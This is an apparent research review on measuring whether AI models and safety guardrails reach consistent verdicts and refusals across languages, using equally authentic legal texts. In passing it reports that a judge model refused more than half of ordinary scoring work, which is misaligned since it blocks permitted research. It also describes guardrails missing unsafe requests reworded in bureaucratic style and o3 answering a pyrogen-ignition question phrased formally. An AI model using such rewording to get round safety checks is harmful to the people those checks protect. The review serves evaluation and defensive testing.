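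The collection also has English versions of about 250 of the laws and Romansh versions of about 80. These translations aren't legally binding, and the lawyers on the team found the English ones occasionally less precise. A tester could compare them separately to see whether gaps involving a non-binding translation are larger than those between the three binding versions.

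## Experiments on verdicts when a model applies the same rule in different languages

A model may answer every question in both Korean and English but reach opposite verdicts on the same case, an inconsistency that counting refusals can't detect.

These changes matter most when a developer uses a model to enforce a written policy. Many chatbots have a guardrail, a second model or filter that checks requests and answers against rules and blocks those that break them. If the guardrail's verdicts depend on the language of the rules, two offices that adopt the same policy in different languages will block different answers.

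### The same policy in two languages

For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a team at Mozilla.ai wrote equivalent English and Farsi versions of a policy for chatbots that advise asylum seekers. Three chatbots answered 30 questions in each language, and three guardrails judged all the answers under both versions of the policy.

GPT-5-nano, which gave a pass or fail, changed its verdict on 10% to 21% of the answers when the policy changed language, depending on which chatbot had written them. Glider scores answers on a five-point scale, and its score changed by at least two points for 36% to 53% of them. FlowJudge's score changed that much for at most 3% of answers, but it gave nearly everything high marks, so the team warns that its stability may only reflect leniency. The team didn't report how often verdicts change when the policy stays in one language, so some of these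 changes may be due to chance.

A tester can't treat every departure from the English verdict as an error, because the English verdict isn't always better. GPT-5-nano failed 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi policy, while a bilingual human reader would have failed none. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) uses exam questions with known answers to separate errors from corrections. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of judgments went from right in English to wrong, and 1.4% went from wrong to right.

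Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, ran a larger test with ten African languages. They gave models dialogues in those languages and a policy that some of the dialogues broke, written either in English or in the dialogue's language. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses violations or flags acceptable answers.

| Model | Policy in English | Policy in the African language |
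|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 67.8 | 75.4 |

GPT-5 wrote the policies and Google Translate translated them. Native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages, so mistranslated rules may have lowered some scores. But mistranslation can't easily explain the 30-point drop for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, because the smaller version lost only 7 points with the same translations. DynaGuard even did better with the translated policies.

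### Accuracy on legal questions in 2025

Earlier work on legal tasks mostly compared accuracy across languages. Ioannou and colleagues gave two Google models multiple-choice questions from Swiss law exams. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 48% right in English and 40% in German. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74% and 51%, so the gap grew as the model improved. However, they don't show that the English and German questions are the same, and the German set may be harder.

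In another experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash classified terms from online contracts as fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. With a basic prompt, it was right 44% of the time in English and 52% in Polish. A more forceful prompt, with an instruction not to hesitate over strong classifications, raised accuracy to 66% in English and 65% in Polish. Accuracy was slightly lower in German (63%) and Italian (61%). Rewording the prompt therefore affected accuracy more than changing the language did.

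Nearly equal accuracy in two languages, like nearly equal refusal rates, doesn't mean that a model gives the same answers in both. If the model's mistakes in English and Polish fell on entirely different terms, it would be right in only one of the two languages for 69% of the terms. Both Gemini models are long out of date, but anyone who reports only accuracy today has the same problem.

### One rule in Korean and English

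Han and Kim compared the verdicts themselves. They used 12 rules for how a counsellor should behave in a conversation with a client, and wrote each rule in four forms. One of the rules concerns a closing summary. Its four forms, slightly shortened, are:

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Affirmative | The counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn. |
| Negated | The counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation. |
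| Conditional | If the client has not declined a summary, the counsellor gives one in the final turn. |
| Exception | The counsellor gives a summary in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has declined one. |

The first two forms mean the same as each other, and so do the last two. Every form had a Korean and an English version, making 96 items in total. Six low-cost models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, applied them to 60 real support conversations translated into Korean and to 144 short invented cases. Within each set of invented cases, only one sentence by the client changed, for example to decline a summary. The researchers also ran the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as a reference, but left it out of the main results.

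Models from different providers agreed less when the rules were in Korean. Their average agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect, was 0.687 with Korean rules and 0.745 with English ones, although the conversations were in Korean both times. The difference is small but very unlikely to be chance. On the invented cases it was larger, and it depended heavily on the form of the rule:

| Form | Agreement with Korean rules | Agreement with English rules |
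|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Across the whole experiment, the odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the three more complex forms as for the affirmative one. Two models from the same company agreed about as often as two from different companies.

These figures compare different models, but consistency has to be measured within a single model. When the same model applied the affirmative and negated forms of a rule, its verdicts differed in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English. For the conditional and exception forms, the rates were 14.9% and 11.0%. Switching between Korean and English while keeping the form the same changed the verdict in 10.8% of cases for affirmative rules and about 15% for the others. Rewording a rule within one language therefore changed verdicts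 about as often as switching languages did.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. On the invented cases with Korean rules, GPT-5.4 nano changed its verdict between equivalent forms 24.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only 3.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 never exceeded 3.5% in either language, so stronger models may have this problem much less. But 9.5% of its verdicts are missing, mostly because it ran out of space before answering. The Claude models may also have had an advantage because Claude wrote the rules.

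### An inverted negation

The negated form of the summary rule produced the clearest error. Let F mean that the counsellor finishes the final turn and S that the counsellor gives a summary. The rule is

not (F and not S)

Once the counsellor has finished, F is true and the rule reduces to "not (not S)", which is S. So the counsellor must summarise, as in the affirmative form.

In one case, the counsellor summarised in the final turn. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "met" under both English forms and the Korean affirmative form. Under the Korean negated form, it answered "violated" and gave the summary as its reason. It had correctly identified the summary but applied the rule as if summaries were prohibited.

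For the summary rule, Han and Kim found 25 instances in which a model's verdict changed between the affirmative and negated forms in Korean but not in English. In 23 of them, the verdict on the negated Korean form was the opposite of the other three verdicts. Most of the drop in agreement on negated Korean rules came from five of the 12 rules. For the other seven, the differences between Korean and English were small, and four of them had higher agreement in Korean.

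Awkward Korean wording may partly explain the gap. Claude drafted all the rules, and no human reviewed them before the models started judging. To check that the Korean and English matched, two models translated the items back and Claude compared the results. This check can catch a wrong meaning but is less likely to catch an awkward sentence, and a double negative that is only stiff in English may be harder to follow in Korean. The Claude judges didn't cause the gap, since it widened when the researchers excluded them.

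Simple remedies had mixed results. Adding an example of a conversation that met the rule and one that broke it didn't narrow the gap between Korean and English. Asking for a reason before the verdict raised agreement from 0.55 to 0.64 in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 in English. But Haiku's reason was accurate and its verdict still wrong, so checking only the reasons would miss the error. More detailed criteria may help more. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), which tested models on judging values, replacing bare definitions with a scoring guide cut the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst languages from 16.3 to 10.6 percentage points.

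### Why this matters for statutes

Counselling rules aren't law, but statutes often use the constructions that caused the trouble. In the tax rule behind the Danish marina case, for example, parking places are an exception to an exemption, so a model has to recognise that the exemption removes the tax and the exception restores it.

Equally authentic versions of a rule can also differ in form. In Hans Röser's wine case, the English version is worded as a prohibition and the German version as a permission. If a model reaches different verdicts on the same wine, the cause may be a negated condition that appears only in the English version. The verdicts would still be inconsistent, since both versions state the same rule, but they wouldn't show that the model is worse at one language than the other.

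A tester can check whether a provision's form affects verdicts by recording that form in every language and including plenty of plain affirmative provisions. If verdicts differ between Finnish and Portuguese only for provisions with exceptions, the model probably has trouble with exceptions in one of the languages. Rewriting some of those provisions as affirmative rules in both languages would test that explanation directly.

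### Scenarios about human rights

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested models on stories about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not on the Declaration's text. The Declaration's language versions don't have equal legal force.

GPT-4.1 wrote 144 short scenarios in English, each about a government restricting one of the rights in Articles 4 to 27. The restrictions were mild or severe, and came in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. In one scenario, everyone who finishes their education must do three months of community service. Google Translate then translated the scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu.

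Eleven models wrote a paragraph about each scenario. The researchers translated the non-English answers into English, and GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). They had first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused more than half the time.

Most models endorsed the restrictions significantly more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied most, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Results in the other languages were closer to those in English.

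The scores record opinions about government measures. The test didn't require a model to decide whether compulsory service breaks the ban on slavery in Article 4, and it didn't use the official Chinese wording of that article. The scenarios also had no correct answers. When four graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios, their averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

Translation errors are another possible cause of the differences. In one scenario, about how much control a government should have, a hurricane leaves much of the country "without power". The Chinese version uses 权力, which means authority, not electricity. In the same scenario, the English version says that monitoring people in shelters "deters criminal activity", but the Romanian has *determină activitatea infracțională*, which means that it causes crime. The researchers checked the translations by translating them back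 into English and measuring their similarity to the original, which averaged 0.95 out of 1 for Chinese. But 权力 would probably be translated back as "power", so this check can miss such errors. Two mistakes in one scenario can't explain a pattern across 144, but they show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee an accurate translation.

Samway and colleagues repeated the experiment with scenarios based on 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty. The average scores were 2.85 in English, 3.00 in Romanian, 3.07 in Russian and 3.39 in Chinese, and all eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English. This supports the result for Chinese, but the repeat didn't include Hindi. The researchers also cite a correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of scenarios. The correlation is between matching articles, so it shows that models tend to accept limits on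 the same rights in both sets, but it isn't evidence about languages.

The Convention is equally authentic in English and French, so it could support a proper test of official texts. A tester would give the model the same facts and the same article in each language, then ask whether the government had violated the article. Samway and colleagues had no French version, and their Convention scenarios described government measures instead of asking the models to apply an article.

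Their models also read and answered in the same language, so the language of either step could have caused the differences. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the input and reasoning languages separately for moral judgments in English and Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted a model's judgments about twice as much as changing the question's language. A tester who supplies a Finnish provision should therefore record, where possible, whether the model reasons about it in Finnish or English.

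### Different readings within one language

A change of verdict between two languages is hard to interpret without knowing how much readings vary within a single language. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn each of ten EU provisions, including articles of the EU's data protection law and its AI Act, into a decision tree. Each tree starts with yes-or-no facts at the bottom and combines them through AND, OR and their negations to reach a legal result at the top, such as "this practice is prohibited".

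A tree therefore works as a function f that gives a verdict for any combination of facts x. Trees A and B disagree wherever

f_A(x) ⊕ f_B(x) = true

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a million for 20 facts, so the researchers used a solver, a program that finds the disagreements without checking every combination separately. Since the models had divided the provisions into different facts, Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the parts of the trees that stood for the same legal idea.

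Of the 360 pairs of trees, 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison. In about half of these, the two trees gave different verdicts on at least one combination of facts. A single far-fetched combination is enough for a pair to count as different, so this result doesn't mean the models would decide half of all real cases differently.

Some of the disagreements were serious, though. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer a person's race. It has an exception that mentions lawfully acquired datasets and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. Eight models' trees split four to four on whether a system for police forces was prohibited. Let P mean that the system categorises biometric data for law enforcement, and L that the data was lawfully acquired. The two readings are

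exempt if P

exempt if P and L

Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 required both conditions, so their trees prohibited the system. The trees from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allowed it. Lawyers also disagree about this clause, so neither group had obviously misread it.

Another split came from a plain mistake by Kimi K2.5. Under the EU directive on unfair contract terms, a term that the seller drafted in advance counts as not individually negotiated, and a seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. Kimi required both advance drafting and a lack of proof, when either is enough. Its tree therefore allowed a gym's limit on liability for injuries that two other models' trees classified as unfair. But the method can't find mistakes that the models share. Kimi and GLM-5.1 both treated advance drafting as part of the definition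 of a term that isn't negotiated, although it is only one way to show that a term wasn't negotiated.

Vernie and Grabmair compared different models and had each produce only one tree per provision, so their results can't show how often a single model would change its reading. Some of the disagreements may also come from errors in matching the trees, which the researchers noticed but didn't count. They gave the models only the article itself, without the definitions and guidelines that a lawyer would consult.

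Still, if eight models disagree about a clause in one language, a single model could easily read it differently in two languages. Before comparing verdicts on Article 5 in English and Finnish, a tester should measure the noise floor in each language, as in a refusal test. Rewording the provision works well for clear rules but is risky here, because anyone who paraphrases the exception in plain English has to decide whether law enforcement use also requires lawfully acquired data, which is the point the models disagree on. The Finnish translators may have faced the same choice, so a lawyer who reads both languages should check whether the Finnish wording allows both readings.

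## Where the test would mislead

A tester could draw the wrong conclusion even after lawyers have confirmed that the Finnish and Portuguese versions of 200 provisions match and bilingual readers have checked the labels. If a model refuses the same few provisions in both languages, it may be consistent only because it already knows these laws or because official prose rarely triggers a refusal. A difference in refusals between the languages can also mislead if the two answers concern different countries or if a separate filter caused the refusal.

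### Laws the model has already seen

EU law is easy to find in training data. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training set of about two trillion tokens, including about 65 billion tokens of EU legislation in all 24 official EU languages and 1.8 billion tokens of UN documents in the UN's six official languages. Developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data secret, but they can use the same public sources.

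A model that recognises an article may answer from memory. If a tester asks it to summarise the Maltese version of an article from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, the model could rely on English commentary even if it understands little of the Maltese. It may also be less likely to refuse a text it recognises as law. The tester would then overestimate how consistently the model handles unfamiliar Maltese texts.

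Rewording a famous provision may not stop a model from recognising it. *OWL* (2025) tested recall of best-selling books in ten languages and found that models often recognised a passage across languages. Shuffling the words or masking some characters made only a modest difference.

The choice of law can matter much more than the language of the question. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) wrote 60 questions about the GDPR and 60 about Saudi Arabia's data protection law, and put them to three models in Arabic and English. Some questions were about which article covers a subject, some included a suggested article that might be wrong, and some were about rules the law doesn't contain. The models had to answer from memory and could always say that no such article exists.

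| Model | Correct on the GDPR | Correct on the Saudi law | Correct in English | Correct in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 89% | 29% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 32% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 46% | 76% | 65% |

The models did badly on questions about the Saudi law in English as well as in Arabic. Comparing English questions about the GDPR with Arabic questions about the Saudi law would therefore show an enormous gap that could be mistaken for an effect of language alone.

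The study doesn't show that language makes no difference. Free usage limits cut the data to 372 of the 720 planned answers, and Gemini's 11-point difference between English and Arabic comes from only 55 answers. The GDPR scores are also so high that they leave little room for a language gap.

Equally authentic texts prevent this mistake because both languages state the same law. But a tester who finds no gap between languages on the GDPR can't assume there is none on an obscure regulation.

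Putting the article in the prompt may not solve the problem. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models to write legal opinions on 81 German exam cases and, separately, to recite 200 provisions from their numbers alone. Models that recited better also tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Giving seven of the models the provisions that the reference solutions cite raised their scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. Stronger models may be better at both tasks, so these results don't prove that memory of the statutes improves the opinions. They do suggest that a model given the text can still do much worse than one that knows the law well.

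A tester can use recitation as a control by asking the model to recite each provision in each language before the main test. Zubaer and colleagues scored recitations with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If that sequence has L words, then

P = L / words in the answer

R = L / words in the official text

score = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect recitation scores 1. The tester can then check whether the refusal gap is larger for provisions that the model can't recite. But regulations repeat stock phrases, so a model can score above 0 by guessing. Comparing each recitation with other articles of the same law shows how much guessing adds to the score.

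Some models refuse to answer this control. *CLaw* (2025) reports that models asked for the text of Chinese statutes sometimes refused on policy grounds, although the statutes are public. Perhaps training them not to reproduce copyrighted text also made them refuse to reproduce laws. The main test should therefore ask for a summary or explanation instead of the full text, or it may count refusals unrelated to what the provision says.

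The simplest control is to use laws published after the model's training ended. The model may still have seen much of the wording, because the European Commission's proposal for a law often appears years earlier. Recently changed provisions are also useful, because if the model's summary matches the old wording, it is answering from memory.

The tester should also include some texts from outside EU law. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, the EU's translation tool scored between 0.86 and 0.96 on EU legal documents, depending on the language, on an automatic measure of translation quality. GPT-4o scored between 0.49 and 0.81. On general texts, the two were about equal. The EU tool may have been trained on the same legal documents, or it may just be good at legal prose. Either way, testing only on EU law would have made it look like a much better translator in general.

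### Statutes don't read like requests

Few people write to a chatbot in the style of the EU's Official Journal. If formal wording makes a refusal less likely, a test on legal texts will underestimate how often models refuse ordinary users.

The best evidence comes from guardrail models, which *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested in 13 language settings. The researchers had models write unsafe requests, then reword them as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with the same unsafe aim. They also made harmless versions of both the original and the reworded requests. The table gives the share of requests each guardrail flagged as unsafe.

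| Guardrail | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, bureaucratic | Harmless, plain | Harmless, bureaucratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 59% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 99% | 97% | 6% | 19% |

The last two columns matter most for a legal test, since its material is mostly harmless. PolyGuard-Qwen wrongly flagged 22% of the plain harmless requests but only 2% of the bureaucratic ones, so a tester who used only formal texts would conclude that it rarely flags harmless requests. BabelGuard wrongly flagged more of the bureaucratic requests than the plain ones, but Zhao and colleagues built it and trained it on requests of this kind.

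The bureaucratic versions also had more context and a better-hidden aim, so style isn't the only possible cause. The results also come from guardrails and may not apply to chat models. Still, OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern when it answered a technical question about igniting a pyrogen but refused the same question in blunter words.

Legal texts could also trigger refusals that ordinary users never encounter. The definition of genocide mentions killing, serious harm and the forced transfer of children within a few lines, and few everyday questions do that. Consistency on treaties is therefore weak evidence of consistency on everyday harmful prompts, and vice versa.

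To measure the effect of style, a tester can have native speakers turn each provision into an everyday question. For the article on explosive chemicals, someone might ask what they are allowed to keep in the garage. The tester then compares the gap between languages in each style:

effect of style on the gap = [R(everyday, Finnish) − R(everyday, Portuguese)] − [R(formal, Finnish) − R(formal, Portuguese)]

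Suppose a model refuses 2% of the official texts in both languages, but 9% of the everyday questions in Finnish and 3% in Portuguese. A test on official texts alone would miss this 6-point gap. But no legislature has certified that the everyday questions mean the same thing in both languages, so the gap could come from differences in meaning, which official texts were meant to rule out.

### The languages with no equally authentic texts

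A model could behave consistently in all 24 EU languages and still be unsafe in others. The laws and treaties that qualify for the test exist mostly in languages with plenty of training data, while researchers have found the largest refusal gaps in languages such as Somali.

Irish and Maltese are the nearest substitutes within the EU, and whether they work depends on the model. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official EU languages. In one game, a player must describe a word without using certain related words. The score, out of 100, combines how often a model finishes a game within the rules with how well it plays.

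| Model | English | Maltese | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 64.3 | 37.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 34.2 | 16.9 |

A test on EU law can't show how a model behaves in a language it barely knows if the model has no weak EU language. This may be true of the two commercial models, which ranked highest. Neither had its worst EU result in Irish or Maltese. GPT-5.4 did worst in Romanian and Claude Opus 4.8 in Spanish, which may reflect chance or flaws in the translated games, since Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once and native speakers checked only six of the 30 versions, not including Irish or Maltese.

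All seven open models did worst in Irish or Maltese among the EU languages, so a tester could learn more from those two languages. But the tester could also mistake poor comprehension for a safety problem. Mistral Large 3, for example, may fail to explain a Maltese article because it doesn't understand the text. Asking the model a few easy questions about each provision, such as whom it binds and what it prohibits, would help to tell the two problems apart.

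A model that converses poorly in a language may still read it well, though. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, a language model had to identify the kinds of personal data a company collected, according to its privacy policy. The model's F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.94 in all 24 EU languages. The policies were machine translations from English, which may be easier to follow than text originally written in Maltese or Irish.

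Maltese may also be a special case, because so much of the available text is official. *Common Corpus* has 3.6 billion tokens of Maltese, more than its 2.9 billion of Romanian, although far more people speak Romanian. Its 65 billion tokens of EU legislation would average 2.7 billion for each of the 24 languages, so EU law could account for most of the Maltese. A model trained on this collection would learn Maltese largely from regulations, and a legal test would overstate how well it handles conversation in Maltese.

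Official texts can't fill this gap, so a claim about how AI models behave in Somali or Yoruba needs prompts in those languages. Dahir's Somali prompts are a better template for those prompts than EU legal texts.

### When a different answer is the right one

A question in German may come from someone who lives under German law. If a model treats the language as a clue to the country, its answers in German and Portuguese may differ and both be correct.

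In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, each in both English and Chinese, about public rules and services such as unemployment insurance. The prompts named no country. With no added instructions, many answers compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5% of the English answers and China's rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones.

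Under the same instruction, the three Chinese-developed models used US rules in 81% of their English answers, so the developer's home country doesn't explain the pattern. But the test can't show that language alone caused the difference, because translation also changed the wording and the providers may add hidden instructions for particular regions.

A model's answers can rightly differ between languages when a test asks it to apply an article to facts, especially if the article comes from a directive, which each EU country carries out through its own laws. The directive on unfair contract terms, for example, lets countries protect consumers more strictly than it requires. If a user describes a gym contract in German and the model applies German law, it may correctly reach a different verdict from the one it gives in Portuguese. A tester who expects identical verdicts would wrongly call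 this inconsistent. This problem is unlikely when the test only asks for a summary of a supplied article.

The model can also infer the wrong country from the language of a request. German is an official language in Austria and Switzerland as well as Germany, and immigrants often ask about local rules in their first language.

The tester can deal with this by naming the country in every prompt. Some prompts should combine a language with a country where few people speak it, such as a question in German about a contract under Portuguese law. If the verdicts agree once the country is fixed, the earlier difference came from the choice of law. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask where the user is or state which country's rules they are using. Asking for the country is good behaviour, so the tester shouldn't count it as a refusal.

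### Whether answers should be the same at all

Zhao and colleagues reject uniform behaviour as a goal. They argue that local regulations and culture define what is safe, so a guardrail should apply different standards in different places. They drew the rules for their benchmark, BabelSafe, from 17 regulatory sources in the original languages, including Saudi guidelines for Arabic and a draft AI law for Turkish. A guardrail that applied the same standards everywhere could do badly on BabelSafe.

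Different laws can justify different answers, but this is less of a problem for the legal test because equally authentic versions state the same law. A benchmark can mislead when it uses language as a stand-in for place. BabelSafe tests Portuguese against Brazil's proposed AI law, but users in Portugal live under the EU's AI Act.

BabelSafe also shows how easily equally authoritative texts can produce different test rules in different languages. Its Italian and Spanish rules come only from the AI Act, which is equally authentic in both languages, but the Italian list has 45 rules in 13 categories and the Spanish list has 40 in nine. GPT-5 extracted the rules separately in each language and may have divided the same content differently. The researchers repeated the extraction in five languages and recovered almost 99% of the rules each time, so chance probably isn't the main cause. A tester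 who turns provisions into a checklist should have a lawyer match the lists across languages, or use the provisions themselves.

People who would use or build such systems also disagree about whether answers should be the same in every language. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. They asked which position was closer to each respondent's own view: that medical answers should rest on current science regardless of language, or that they should reflect the medical approaches of the culture in which people speak the language.

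Among medical professionals, 35% in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States chose adaptation. The difference between Germany and the United States was statistically significant. Specialists in language technology were divided too, while at least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation.

The results don't show whether respondents were thinking of the medical content or of how to explain it. Someone might want the same treatment recommended everywhere but explained differently. Respondents could answer "other", but the researchers assigned those answers to one of the two positions where possible and left out the rest. The second position also ties language to culture, a link that Bui and colleagues warn is weak. A question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

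They also point out that no medical benchmark separates questions with one right answer everywhere from those where local practice may matter. Equally authentic laws have an advantage here because the lawmaker has already decided that a provision has the same content in every language. A model may still explain it more formally in German than in Spanish, so the tester should compare the content of the answers, not their tone. But it is hard to see how respect for local culture could justify summarising a public law in one language and refusing in another.

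### Filters outside the model

A refusal may come from a provider's filter instead of the model, as could have happened with Gemini in the Swiss voting experiment. A tester who ignores this may blame the model's safety training for a difference between languages that the filter caused.

Suppose a filter blocks a share k of the requests and the model refuses a share m of the rest. The observed refusal rate is

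k + (1 − k) × m

If the model refuses 4% of requests in both Finnish and Portuguese, but a separate filter blocks 10% of the Finnish requests and 1% of the Portuguese ones, the observed refusal rates are 13.6% and 5.0%. The filter accounts for the whole 8.6-point gap.

A provider that switched filters could change a chatbot's refusal rate without changing the model. In the BabelSafe tests, guardrails wrongly flagged between 0% (OpenAI's moderation tool) and 46% (the smallest version of Llama Guard 3) of plain harmless requests. OpenAI's tool also missed nearly all the unsafe requests.

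With an open model, the tester can avoid this problem by running it without a filter, as Kucherenko's team did. With a closed model, the tester can save the full technical response, which sometimes shows that a filter intervened. It also helps to record errors. When Zubaer and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to recite German provisions, three prompts produced a server error on every attempt. The cause may have been an ordinary fault, but if the same articles kept failing in one language and not in another, it would be reasonable to suspect a filter.

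A tester who can't separate the effects of the model from those of the rest of the service should draw conclusions only about the service, as Wang and Suresh do with their own results. The test can then show that Finnish users get fewer answers than Portuguese users, but not that the model needs retraining.
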